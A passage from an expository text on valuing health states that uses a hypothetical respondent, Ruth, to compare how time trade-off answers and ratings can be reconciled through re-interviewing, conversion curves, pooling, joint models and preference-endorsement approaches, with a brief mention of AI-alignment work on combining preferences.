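Only Ruth can say whether she meant 0.85, 0.55 or something else. Once repeated questions have made random error an unlikely explanation, the interviewer can show her both answers and ask what she thinks of them. A respondent who learns that her answers conflict may feel caught out and change one without believing the new answer. Most of the precautions below are meant to prevent this.

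### How to show someone two conflicting answers

1. Show both answers side by side, in random order, without naming the methods.
2. Explain what each answer implies.
3. Let her change either answer, change both, keep both, or say that she is unsure.
4. Record the original answers, any new ones and her reasons.
5. A few weeks later, ask both original questions again without reminding her of her earlier answers.

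The interviewer might begin by saying, "You valued this state in two ways, and the answers were different. That happens to many people, sometimes for good reasons. How does each answer look to you now?" Words like "inconsistent" and "mistake" would suggest that the respondent ought to change an answer.

The explanation should use the terms of both methods:

| | If the state is worth 0.85 | If the state is worth 0.55 |
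| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten years in the state are as good as | 8.5 healthy years | 5.5 healthy years |
| Share of the distance from dead to full health that a cure would cover | 15% | 45% |
| Seven healthy years, or ten in the state? | Ten in the state | Seven healthy years |

Ruth might abandon her rating if the interviewer mentioned only years, because giving up four and a half years sounds extreme. If he mentioned only distances, she might instead abandon her TTO answer, because 15% sounds too small for constant pain.

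"Keep both" has to be an option because both answers may be correct, for example if Ruth thought of her daughter only when trading years. "Unsure" is useful too, because without it someone with no settled preference has to pick a number, which the researcher can't tell from a firm answer.

Suppose Ruth lowers her TTO value to 0.70 and keeps her rating at 0.55. The remaining gap of 0.15 can't be judged against the 0.27 that random error could produce, because that limit assumes independent errors and she chose the new TTO value while looking at her rating. The later session is a better test. If she then gives about 0.70 and 0.55, her change of mind has lasted, but if she goes back to 0.85 and 0.55, it probably hasn't.

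### Which number did students prefer?

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020), in *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?*, ran a lab experiment similar to this procedure. First, 119 business students valued five health states by TTO and by standard gamble. The researchers then explained QALYs and showed each student the two values for each state on a graph, labelled A and B in random order. The student chose the value that better represented the state and could then adjust that value.

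Students chose the TTO value in 349 of 595 cases (59%). The percentages below come from the counts for each state in Lipman's doctoral thesis, *Decisions About Health* (2020), which includes the study.

| State, mildest first | Chose the TTO value | Chose the lower value, when the two differed | Adjusted the chosen value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21211 | 53% | 48% | 50% |
| 31221 | 56% | 66% | 50% |
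| 31231 | 52% | 66% | 58% |
| 31341 | 66% | 82% | 58% |
| 33342 | 66% | 77% | 65% |

The preference for TTO was statistically significant only for the two most severe states. Lipman sees the overall result as support for Bleichrodt's argument that the biases in TTO partly cancel out.

But the students may have preferred lower numbers. They didn't know which method had produced which value, and TTO usually produced the lower one. They chose the TTO value 70% of the time when it was the lower of the two, but only 37% of the time when it was the higher. If each method had given the lower value equally often, and these rates had stayed the same, they would have chosen the TTO value about 54% of the time. Only 18% of students chose the TTO value for all five states, and 5% chose the gamble value for all five.

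Students adjusted the value they had chosen in 333 of the 595 cases, 206 times downwards and 127 times upwards. For every state except the mildest, the median final value was below the medians from both methods, but it was significantly below the TTO value only for the two most severe states. Most revisions in the 2022 interviews with the Dutch public were also downwards.

The experiment can't show whether Ruth should trust her rating, because the students never gave ratings in a separate task. The final step also resembled direct rating. Lipman points out that the display looked like a visual analogue scale, and that ratings are generally lower than values from the other two methods. Students may have judged afresh where the state belonged on the line, picked whichever value was closer to that point, and moved it there. That would explain both their preference for the lower value and the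 downward adjustments.

To study a conflict like Ruth's, researchers would have to show people a TTO value and a rating. They could show half the respondents both values on a line and describe them to the other half as trades of years. If people favoured the lower value only when they saw the line, the line would probably be the cause.

### The feedback step in EuroQol interviews

EuroQol interviews now include a simpler form of confrontation. After the ten composite TTO tasks, the screen lists the ten states in the order implied by the respondent's values, and she flags any she would reconsider. Because she reviews only their order, this step is poorly suited to finding a bias that raises or lowers all her values.

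In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population*, Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner (2017) tested this step in 2014. They randomly assigned 200 people to the existing interview or to a version with three changes. Respondents in the new version ranked the states on cards first, left the states they considered worse than dead until the end, and reviewed their answers in the feedback step, where they could remove an answer but not replace it. Of the 100 people who had this version, 40 removed at least one answer. They removed 67 of the group's 1,000 answers, most often those for 55555, the worst state.

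| | Before removal | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that were illogical | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Respondents with at least one illogical answer | 13% | 6% |
| Respondents who did not value 55555 lowest | 6% | 1% |

The step took just over three minutes and did not significantly change the mean values. The number of illogical answers fell by only about seven, so most of the 67 answers respondents removed probably broke no logical rule. Respondents may have been reconsidering closer judgements, such as whether severe pain is worse than severe anxiety. About half of the illogical answers remained, even though respondents had just reviewed the list.

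People flagged fewer answers in Jordan. Al Rabayah, Roudijk and colleagues (2024), in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan*, report that 301 respondents flagged 95 of 3,010 answers, or 3.2%. The share of interviews with inconsistencies fell from 9% to 7%. The German respondents may have flagged more because they had already ranked the cards, which stayed on the table during the TTO tasks, so they could notice when their TTO answers disagreed with their ranking. But the ranking added about ten minutes, many respondents found it too hard, and the German researchers dropped it from their main study.

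### What happens to the flagged answers

The new UK values, which NICE has since adopted, leave out every flagged answer. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with a representative sample of 1,200 adults, 92% by video, covering 102 health states. The summary of the journal version, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), adds that each person valued ten states, which makes about 12,000 answers. If people flagged answers at the Jordanian or German rate, the researchers would have excluded about 380 to 800 answers.

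The researchers planned the exclusion before they estimated the values, so they couldn't have chosen it for its effect on the results. According to NICE, a separate quality control team reviewed the protocol, checked the data at set points and looked for errors in the modelling.

The new value set gives more relative weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities than the older three-level UK set. *EQ-5D population norms for England* compares the new values with the earlier five-level values for England. The worst state is valued at −0.567 in the new set and −0.285 in the earlier one. The two five-level sets are based on different populations, elicitation tasks and statistical models, so this difference doesn't show the effect of excluding flagged answers. The German trial suggests that excluding them has little effect on average values.

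Deleting flagged answers is quick, but the resulting mean can differ from the one you would get by asking the respondents again. Suppose nine people value 55555 at −0.4, and a tenth person gives 0.6 by mistake and then flags it. The mean is −0.30 with her answer and −0.40 without it. If the interviewer had asked her again and she had said −0.9, the mean would have been −0.45. Deleting her answer gives the same mean as assuming she agreed with the other nine. A statistical model that uses her answers about other states can reduce this problem, but it still only estimates her value for this one.

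If the respondent can see the ordered list when she is asked again, she may pick a number that puts the state between its neighbours, without thinking about how many years she would give up. The interviewer should hide the list and run the whole TTO search again. It is also worth asking her to revalue one or two states she didn't flag, because any second answer may differ from the first.

A researcher with both the original and the new answers can estimate the values in three ways: with every original answer, with the flagged answers deleted, and with the flagged answers replaced by the new ones. If all three lead to the same decision, the choice between them doesn't matter. If they lead to different decisions, the new answers deserve the most weight, provided respondents repeat them when the interviewer asks again later.

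### People who reconsider their choices between gambles

Economists and psychologists have also asked people to reconsider choices that break rules of rational choice. Under one such rule, the independence axiom, if two gambles share the same chance of the same outcome, changing that outcome in both should not change which gamble a person prefers.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students choices that often lead people to violate the axiom, then showed them an argument for following it and an argument against. Most students kept their original choices, and those who changed did not, on balance, move towards the axiom. The students in the experiments by Stalmeier and colleagues were also reluctant to change their answers about health.

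Respondents in later experiments were more willing to revise their answers. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked Cornell students about imaginary retirement investments, then showed them where their choices conflicted. On average, the students' revised choices followed almost all the rules more closely.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. When someone's choices broke a rule she had selected, she could change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict alone. Many people wanted to follow the standard rules and changed their choices to fit them.

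The results may differ because Slovic and Tversky showed people someone else's arguments, while the later researchers showed people their own answers. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach would also suit Ruth. Before showing her the two values, the interviewer could ask whether she thinks a rating and a trade of years should give the same value for a state. If she says yes, her conflict breaks a rule she accepts. If she says no, her reason may show that she understood the questions differently, and the case for asking her to make the values match is weaker.

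### Do people revise to please the interviewer?

A demand effect occurs when people behave as they think the researcher wants. If Ruth changes 0.85 to 0.70, she may have reconsidered, she may have felt that the interviewer expected her to resolve the conflict, or she may just want to look consistent. Anyone who can see both numbers can make them agree, so having fewer conflicts is weak evidence that the new answers are better.

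In 61 of the Dutch students' 595 cases, TTO and the standard gamble had given the same value, so there was no conflict to resolve. The students still adjusted the value in 23 of those cases, or 38%, compared with 58% when the methods disagreed. Some of those 23 changes may have been real improvements, since two methods can agree on a value that the student thinks is wrong. But some students may have made changes only because the instructions invited them to.

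A wish to look consistent doesn't explain the students' adjustments well. When the methods disagreed, students who wanted to look consistent should have adjusted their chosen value towards the other one, but 175 of 310 adjustments (56%) moved away from it. This only partly answers the objection, because choosing one value had already removed the conflict, so the students had no need to bring the two together.

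The risk of pressure is greater in a personal interview. The German interviewers reported that they had to strongly encourage some respondents to review their ten states, and a reluctant respondent could easily take that as a hint that something was wrong. When Ludwig and colleagues asked respondents to assess the interviewers, they guarded against this kind of influence by giving them a questionnaire to fill in later and return by post, although only 48% returned it. For the same reason, Ruth should make any revisions privately on a screen, after the interviewer has explained the choices and stepped away.

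Researchers also need a comparison group that answers the questions again without seeing any conflict. If both groups' values change by the same amount, repetition explains the change better than reflection on the conflict does. Researchers can also randomise which of the two answers appears first. If people tend to move towards the one they see first, they are probably looking for guidance.

As a further control, Nielsen and Rehbeck offered people rules that contradicted the standard ones. People selected these much less often, so they weren't just agreeing to any rule they were shown. A health interviewer could add a similar control by asking, in the same neutral words, about a pair of answers that don't conflict. Someone who changes those answers too is probably doing so because they were asked about them.

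The most informative test is whether the revised value predicts choices the respondent has not yet made. Suppose Ruth settles on 0.70. A few weeks later, the interviewer offers her two new choices, mixed with others about different states:

| Choice | Predicted by 0.85 | Predicted by 0.70 | Predicted by 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight healthy years, or ten in the state | Ten in the state | Eight healthy years | Eight healthy years |
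| Six healthy years, or ten in the state | Ten in the state | Ten in the state | Six healthy years |

If she takes the eight healthy years but refuses the six, her choices fit her revised value of 0.70 but neither of her original values. A number she chose only to end an awkward moment would be less likely to predict her choices. One pair of choices could fit by luck, so the researcher needs several choices from each person, or choices from many people.

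These choices involve trading years, so they may favour TTO answers. The interviewer should also ask Ruth to compare improvements. If the state is worth 0.70, curing it is an improvement of 0.30, and going from being dead to living in it is an improvement of 0.70. If the state is worth 0.55, the improvements are 0.45 and 0.55. She could compare each of these with improvements between other states she has valued, which would test the distances on her rating scale without asking her to give up time.

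### Does it help to discuss the answers with someone else?

Another person might point out something Ruth had missed, such as how long the pain would last. But discussion also adds social pressure, and a group can settle on an answer that some of its members don't believe.

In *A comparison of individual and collective decision making* (2020), Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the effect of discussion in an experiment with 163 students. Everyone first valued three health states alone, using both TTO and the standard gamble. Then 98 students formed pairs and repeated the tasks together, talking freely until they reached answers that satisfied them both. The other 65 worked alone on an unrelated task. Everyone then valued the states alone again.

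Values rose by about 0.03 with each repetition, whether or not people had discussed them. Among the students who never talked to a partner, the mean TTO value for the most severe state, 32322, rose from 0.50 to 0.56. The estimated effect of discussion was only 0.01 and was not statistically significant. Discussion also did not reduce the gap between TTO and the standard gamble. A study of revised answers needs a comparison group because, without one, the researchers could have credited discussion with a change that came from practice.

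Some earlier studies found that values changed after people discussed them in a panel. Attema and colleagues point out that these studies often lacked a comparison group, so practice may explain their results too.

The pairs' answers were not clearly better either. The students assigned to pairs had started with more errors in putting the states in a logical order, and discussion only brought them up to the level of the other students. When the researchers repeated a standard gamble question, the pairs' two answers differed significantly, while those of students working alone did not.

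These students were similar in age and background, so they may have had little to teach each other. Attema and colleagues suggest testing more varied pairs, such as a doctor with a patient or a student with a retired person. They did not record the conversations, so we can't tell whether one partner persuaded the other or just insisted for longer. Future studies could record the discussion and then have each person answer alone, as these students did. If Ruth gave 0.70 in a pair but went back to 0.85 on her own, the 0.70 was probably a compromise with her partner.

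## Resolving conflicts by calculation or by principle

Researchers can't always go back to Ruth, who may have answered years ago as one of a thousand people in a dataset. Whoever analyses the data has to decide what to do with her 0.85 and 0.55. They can settle some of these conflicts by calculation. Others depend on what the value of a health state is supposed to mean, and applying a formula to them only hides the fact that somebody has made a decision.

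### Converting ratings into time trade-off values

In 1976, George Torrance linked ratings to TTO values with a simple curve:

TTO = 1 − (1 − rating)^a

Both values run from 0 to 1, so 1 − rating is how far the state falls short of full health. The curve raises that shortfall to the power a. If a is 1, the two methods agree. If a is 2, a state rated at 0.5 has a shortfall of 0.5² = 0.25 and therefore a TTO value of 0.75. Ratings of 0 and 1 convert to TTO values of 0 and 1 whatever a is.

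One state is enough to estimate a, because the formula rearranges to a = ln(1 − TTO)/ln(1 − rating). The Dutch students gave state 11122 a mean rating of 0.550 and a mean TTO value of 0.860, so a = ln 0.14/ln 0.45 = 2.5. Krabbe and colleagues fitted the curve to the means for all 13 states and got rating = 1 − (1 − TTO)^0.42, which corresponds to a = 1/0.42, or about 2.4.

| State | Mean rating | Mean TTO | a from this state alone | TTO predicted with a = 2.4 |
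| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11211 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| 11122 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| 33321 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 0.52 |
| 22323 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 3.3 | 0.49 |
| 22233 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| 33332 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 0.24 |

The fitted curve, with one exponent, accounts for 96% of the variation in the mean ratings. It also converts Ruth's 0.55 to 0.85, so her conflict seems to disappear.

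The curve fits 22323 poorly because a rising curve never changes the order of two states. The students rated 22323 slightly below 33321 on average, but their mean TTO value for it was 0.13 higher. The converted ratings still put it below 33321. The same problem can arise with one person's answers. Suppose Ruth's neighbour rates state A at 0.6 and state B at 0.5, but his TTO values are 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. To match both TTO values, a curve would have to slope downwards between 0.5 and 0.6, so it would reverse other pairs of states that he had ordered the same way by both methods.

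The curve also cannot change whether a state counts as better or worse than dead. If dead is 0 and someone rates a state at 0.10, the converted value is positive for every positive a. Yet in the British interviews, some people rated a state above dead and then said they would rather die at once than live in it for ten years.

Another problem is that studies give different exponents. Krabbe and colleagues compare their own with four others: Torrance's original estimate, one by Stiggelbout and co-authors, one that Loomes calculated from older data, and an unpublished one from Busschbach. The table shows how each exponent would change Ruth's rating.

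| Source of the curve | Exponent as published | a | Ruth's 0.55 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stiggelbout | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| Torrance | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| Loomes | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.77 |
| Busschbach | 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.82 |
| Krabbe | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.85 |

The choice of curve moves her value by 0.14, nearly half the gap the curve is supposed to close. Krabbe and colleagues suggest that the range of states explains some of the variation. None of Torrance's 18 descriptions had a very high or very low value, and each of Stiggelbout's respondents valued only their own health. An exponent from one study is therefore a poor guide to another that used different states or a different scale.

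The curve also describes averages, so it can mislead when applied to individuals. Suppose two people rate a state at 0.35 and 0.75. Their mean rating, 0.55, converts to 0.85. Converting each rating first gives 0.64 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.80. Since Krabbe and colleagues fitted their curve to means, converting the mean is the consistent choice, but it gives no reliable value for either person. Individual students' ratings and TTO values were only weakly correlated, so a person's rating is a poor predictor of how much time that person would give up.

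The exponent is easy to apply in the wrong direction. Wittrup-Jensen and colleagues converted a set of Danish ratings with an exponent of 0.66. In their formula, an exponent below 1 lowers every value between dead and full health, so Ruth's 0.55 would become 0.41. After the conversion, fewer of the Danish values were as high as the TTO values they were meant to match. The exponent may have come from a curve fitted in the opposite direction, like the published exponents in the table. The conversion did not improve the correlation with the TTO values, and Wittrup-Jensen and colleagues advise using converted ratings only as a last resort.

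They also point out that economic theory gives no reason to treat a rating as a preference just because it has been raised to a power. The algebra works equally well in reverse. With the exponent of 0.42, Ruth's TTO value of 0.85 becomes a rating of 0.55. Converting her rating to match her TTO value therefore assumes that TTO is the standard, and that assumption needs a justification other than the curve.

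### Averaging two estimates

If two studies measure the same thing and differ only by random error, averaging them gives a better estimate than either alone. The usual method is inverse-variance pooling, which weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error. Suppose one study values a state at 0.62 with a standard error of 0.04 and another at 0.70 with a standard error of 0.06. The weights are 1/0.04² = 625 and 1/0.06² = 278, so the pooled value is

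(625 × 0.62 + 278 × 0.70)/(625 + 278) = 0.64.

The pooled estimate has a standard error of 1/√903 = 0.03, smaller than that of either study. Pooling is reasonable here because the two studies' estimates differ by 0.08, only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, √(0.04² + 0.06²) = 0.07.

Suppose the second study had found 0.86. The difference would be 0.24, or 3.3 standard errors, and random error would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. The formula would give a pooled estimate of 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.76. This estimate looks more precise than either study's, but its interval excludes both of the original estimates.

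A random-effects model, which allows the studies to differ by more than random error, gives a more realistic interval. Here it estimates the value at 0.74, with an interval from about 0.50 to 0.97. But the model treats the studies as a random sample from a larger collection whose errors average out to zero. That assumption is hard to defend for one TTO study and one rating study, because nobody chose the two methods at random and their errors have known causes. It may be plausible for twenty studies in different hospitals. The wide interval is a useful warning, but there is no special reason to think 0.74 is the right value.

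Inverse-variance pooling also gives more weight to the more consistent method, even if it is less valid. With the reliabilities assumed earlier for Ruth's case, random error has a standard deviation of 0.11 for her TTO value and 0.08 for her rating. Her pooled value would be 0.65, closer to the rating because ratings vary less from one occasion to the next. If the other cards on the line had lowered her rating, they would lower it every time, and pooling would still give the rating more weight because it was consistent.

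Converting the rating first doesn't help. With the Krabbe exponent, her 0.55 becomes 0.85 and the two values agree exactly, but this doesn't justify pooling them, because Krabbe and colleagues chose that exponent to make ratings match TTO values. If loss aversion had raised every student's TTO value by 0.10, the fitted curve would have raised the converted ratings by about the same amount. Counting the converted rating as independent evidence about the level of the state's value therefore uses the TTO data twice.

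Converted ratings can still help compare the two methods. A researcher could fit the curve to twelve states and check how well it predicts the TTO value of the thirteenth. A good prediction would show that the two methods space the states in a related way, but not that either method's values are at the right level.

### Estimating one set of values from two kinds of answer

A joint model assumes that each health state has one underlying value and uses both kinds of answer to estimate it, so neither set of answers has to be converted into the other. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Valuing health‐related quality of life* to produce values for England from TTO answers and paired choices. In home interviews, 996 people each valued ten states by TTO and made seven choices between pairs of states.

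The model starts the underlying value of a state at 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem. Each of the five dimensions has four levels of problem, so there are 20 amounts to estimate. For example, state 23245 loses 0.058 for slight problems with walking, 0.080 for moderate problems with self-care, 0.050 for slight problems with usual activities, 0.276 for severe pain and 0.289 for extreme anxiety or depression, which leaves 0.247. Ruth's moderate pain and moderate anxiety have the code 11133 in this five-level version, and the same calculation gives 0.81.

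Two equations connect these values, v, to what people said. In its simplest form, the equation for TTO is

TTO answer = v + random error.

A common equation for the choices is

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(−k(v_A − v_B))).

The scale factor k shows how strongly a difference in value affects people's choices. If k is 5, a difference of 0.20 means that 73% of people choose the better state, and a difference of 0.05 means that 56% do. Each equation gives a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers for a given set of values. The model multiplies the two likelihoods together, and its estimates are the values and the k that best fit both kinds of answer.

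The choices can't set the level of the values, because the pairs mentioned neither death nor how long the state would last. If the TTO answers all moved halfway towards 1, the model could fit the same choices by doubling k. But the choices do add evidence about how much each health problem counts relative to the others. Devlin and colleagues also fitted a simpler model to each kind of answer separately, with one weight for each dimension. The choice weights add up to 5.1 times the total of the TTO weights, which gives a rough idea of the scale factor.

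| Dimension | Weight from TTO | Weight from choices | Choice weight divided by 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobility | 0.055 | 0.332 | 0.065 |
| Self-care | 0.043 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Usual activities | 0.050 | 0.201 | 0.039 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.081 | 0.412 | 0.081 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.077 | 0.389 | 0.076 |

After rescaling, the methods give very similar results for pain and anxiety. They differ on whether self-care matters more than usual activities, and no value of k can remove that difference, just as no exponent can reverse the order of two states. The joint model therefore has to be a compromise. In its published values, being unable to wash or dress lowers a state's value by 0.203 and being unable to do usual activities lowers it by 0.184, the same order as in the choice data.

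Like inverse-variance pooling, such compromises depend on how many answers of each kind there are and how noisy they are, not on which method is more valid. The model also assumes that one scale factor applies everywhere, so it will estimate a small difference as a large one if the difference is easy to see, as in the British online survey. Researchers should publish the separate estimates alongside the joint ones, as Devlin and colleagues did for the five weights, so that readers can see where the methods disagree.

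### The dispute over England's values

NICE declined to use these values. In a review published in 2020, Mónica Hernández Alava, Stephen Pudney and Allan Wailoo criticised the quality of the study's TTO data and the design of its statistical model. They also argued that the estimation had not converged, meaning that the computer's successive estimates had not settled down. Ben van Hout and the rest of the study team replied that the review overstated the problems and that changes to the model made little difference to the values.

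The original paper had already reported many of the weaknesses in the data. Answers clustered at 1, 0.5 and 0. Only 145 of the 9,960 TTO answers, or 1.5%, fell between 0 and −0.5, while 400 were at −1, the lowest value available. The share of states that people valued as worse than dead depended on the interviewer. The fieldwork ran from November 2012 to May 2013, before EuroQol introduced its stricter checks on interviewers. The 48 interviewers did about 21 interviews each, far fewer than EuroQol now recommends.

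The team dropped the TTO answers of 23 people who had given all ten states the same value and 61 who had valued the worst state no lower than the mildest one they saw. That left 912 people. Of these, 150 had valued more than one state at 0, and the team treated each such 0 as "0 or lower", assuming these people were unwilling to go below 0. They treated the 0 the same way for 27 people who had valued the worst state at 0 but given negative values to several milder ones. They also treated answers of 1 as cut off at the top of the scale, because error can only push those answers down.

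*New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* (Feng, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) sets out the modelling in more detail. The final model allowed for three groups of respondents who used the TTO scale differently, and its restrictions prevented a worse problem from raising a state's value. Without those restrictions, some estimates based on TTO data were illogical.

All these decisions are defensible, and Devlin and colleagues argue that keeping every answer unchanged would also have required arbitrary assumptions. But the decisions affect the results most at the bottom of the scale, where the data were weakest. Someone who answered 0 because she would rather die than live in a state, but didn't know she could go lower, looks the same in the data as someone who considers the state exactly as bad as being dead. Treating her 0 as "0 or lower" gives severe states lower values, and how much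 lower depends on what the model assumes about the negative values that respondents like her might have given.

The team's reply is therefore more convincing about the model than about the data. If several models give similar values, the choice between them matters little, but they all use the same interviews, so an interviewer who failed to explain negative values would have affected every model's results. Only interviewing more people under better supervision could fully answer this objection, and the new UK study did that.

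### Conflicts that calculation can't settle

Even perfect data would not show whether Ruth's reluctance to give up years is an error or part of what she values. The answer matters if she has to choose between eight healthy years and ten years in her present state, because her TTO value implies she should keep the ten years, while her rating implies she should take the eight.

The payer's decision about Ruth's cure depends on the same choice. The cure costs £60,000 and produces 10 × (1 − v) QALYs, so it costs £30,000 per QALY when v is 0.80, meaning that eight healthy years are as good as ten years in the state.

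One approach is to choose the method whose question is closest to the decision. Both Ruth and the payer have to weigh health against length of life, and the TTO question is about that exchange, so the value is 0.85. This is the simplest approach, and it lets a payer announce its method before anyone knows which treatments will benefit. However, answers to the right question can still be biased. People also use published value sets for other purposes. Hospitals, for example, use them to compare patients' health before and after surgery, which doesn't involve giving up length of life.

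Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel take a more cautious view in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They wanted economists to be able to judge what is good for people whose choices change with how the options are presented. Under their rule, one option is better than another for a person only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, in any acceptable version of the choice. They exclude cases where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If her remaining choices conflict, the rule does not rank the options.

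Strictly, their rule applies only to choices, so it would exclude Ruth's rating. If we extend it to every acceptable way of asking, and accept both of her answers, her value lies between 0.55 and 0.85. She is then better off with nine healthy years than with ten in the state, and better off with ten in the state than with five healthy years. The rule doesn't settle how ten years in the state compares with anything between 5.5 and 8.5 healthy years, including eight.

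If a verdict requires every method to agree, accepting another method can't add verdicts and may remove some. With enough methods, the rule would give very few verdicts between similar states. The methods can also agree on a wrong answer if they all share a bias. Still, the few verdicts the rule gives are hard to dispute, because they don't depend on any theory of which answer is mistaken.

Many behavioural economists are more ambitious and try to work out what a person would want if she made no errors, for example by applying theory-based corrections to TTO. With the earlier correction for loss aversion, Ruth's TTO value is 0.74, so she should take the eight healthy years.

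Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, although psychologists have found no such agent. They discuss a cafeteria customer whose choice of food depends on what is at the front of the display. Perfect reasoning wouldn't tell her whether she really prefers cake or fruit, because wanting what is in front of her isn't a mistake in reasoning. If we remove every such influence, there may be no preference left.

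Correcting Ruth's answers for loss aversion replaces her coefficient of 2 with 1, which assumes that a neutral version of Ruth would feel the loss of a year exactly as strongly as the gain of one. Nothing in her answers shows that such a version exists. Corrections are easier to justify when the person herself would recognise the error. If Ruth forgot that the state lasts ten years, or misread a card, she made a factual mistake and would probably want the researcher to fix it.

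When a person's answers conflict, one option is to ask her which of her preferences she endorses. People have preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they worried less about money. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, has proposed using them to combine a person's contradictory preferences into one utility function for an AI system to follow. His procedure starts with separate judgements, each weighted by how strongly the person holds it. It then raises the weight of those she endorses, lowers the weight of those she would rather not have, and adds everything up. The post *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent and reports that there may be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

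Suppose Ruth's two answers start with equal weights, which gives an average of 0.70. If she says that she doesn't want fear of losing time to run her life, the researcher might halve the weight of her TTO answer, which lowers the value to 0.65. If she says instead that staying alive for her daughter is one of the most important things about her, the researcher might give the TTO answer nine times the weight of the rating, which raises the value to 0.82. She should refuse the eight healthy years only if the TTO answer has more than five times the weight of the rating.

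Here Ruth judges the reasons behind her answers rather than revising the answers herself, and the researcher calculates the number. But the number depends on weights that the researcher has to invent. Her reply may also depend on whether a reason is worded as "fear of losing time" or "wanting to be there for your daughter". Adding is also only one way to combine preferences. Suppose one option scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two of her preferences, while another scores 0.5 on both. The first option has the higher sum, but a rule that compares each option's lowest score favours the second. Armstrong has considered rules of both kinds.

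There may also be no exchange rate to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that representing values with a utility function ignores that some of them may be incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Ruth may care about both relief from pain and time with her daughter without there being any fact about how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. In that case, the gap in Bernheim and Rangel's rule describes her accurately, and any single number would be more precise than her values are.

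The table shows what each approach implies for Ruth's choice and for the payer.

| Approach | Value of the state | Eight healthy years, or ten in the state? | Cost per QALY of the cure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the method closest to the decision | 0.85 | Ten in the state | £40,000 |
| Keep only what both methods agree on | 0.55 to 0.85 | No verdict | £13,300 to £40,000 |
| Remove loss aversion | 0.74 | Eight healthy years | £23,100 |
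| Ask what she endorses: she rejects her fear of losing time | 0.65 | Eight healthy years | £17,100 |
| Ask what she endorses: she wants to stay for her daughter | 0.82 | Ten in the state | £33,300 |

The main disagreement is over who decides whether Ruth's reluctance is an error. Analysts who remove loss aversion from her answers rely on a theory to decide, while those who ask what she endorses let her decide. For Ruth's own treatment, her view should prevail, and her doctor can discuss it with her without calculating any weights. A payer can't have that conversation with every patient, and it needs to treat similar cases alike. It has good reason to choose the method that most closely matches its decision, as long as it discloses the choice and checks whether its conclusions depend on it.

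### Reporting a range

The first step of the check is to repeat the whole calculation with each acceptable method. Ruth's two answers lead to opposite decisions about the cure at a limit of £30,000 per QALY, but to the same decision at £50,000, where the cure would be too expensive only if the state's value exceeded 0.88.

Some decisions stay the same across a wide range of values. Suppose the life-extending treatment also costs £60,000 and the payer can afford only one of the two. Extending life produces 10 × v QALYs and the cure produces 10 × (1 − v), so extending life produces more whenever v is above 0.5. The whole range from 0.55 to 0.85 is above 0.5, so the payer can make this choice without resolving Ruth's conflict.

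Researchers should use the same method throughout each calculation. Suppose a treatment moves patients from health state 22233 to 11122. On the Dutch students' 100-point scales, the improvement is 41 points by TTO and 33 by rating. If a researcher instead took the lowest and highest values for each state, the improvement could be anything from 10 points (a rating of 55 minus a TTO value of 45) to 64 points (a TTO value of 86 minus a rating of 22). That range is much too wide, because both extremes use one method for health before treatment and the other for health afterwards, a combination that reflects nobody's opinion.

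A range for severe states may also understate how much the choice of values matters for mild ones. Before England had its own five-level values, analysts used a "crosswalk", which converts five-level answers into values from the older three-level set. Devlin and colleagues report both. Curing someone in the worst state, 55555, gains 1.285 a year with the English values and 1.594 with the crosswalk, about a quarter more. Curing slight problems with walking gains 0.058 with the English values and 0.123 with the crosswalk, more than twice as much.

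Reports should give a value and a confidence interval for each method. The range across methods is not a confidence interval, because interviewing more people wouldn't close the gap between the methods. Nothing in the data makes the midpoint of 0.70 more probable than 0.60 or 0.80. Researchers also need a better reason to include a method than its availability. Adding a willingness-to-pay figure that they don't trust would widen the range without giving the payer useful information.

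For a group, it helps to report how many people's two answers lead to the same decision. Suppose that, of 100 respondents, 45 have both values below 0.80, 20 have both above it, and 35 have one on each side. The payer then knows that the choice of method makes no difference for 65 of them, which the two means would not show.

When the decision does change within the range, the most useful figure is the value at which it changes. The researcher can report that the cure is worth funding at £30,000 per QALY if the state is worth no more than 0.80. The payer then only has to decide whether a value above or below 0.80 is more plausible. The researcher can also test this threshold by asking a fresh sample to choose between eight healthy years and ten in the state. Half should see the choice described as giving up two years of life, and half as giving up good health to gain two years. If most people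 make the same choice under both descriptions, the payer has a much better basis for its decision than an average of 0.55 and 0.85.

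## Collecting human judgements to train AI systems

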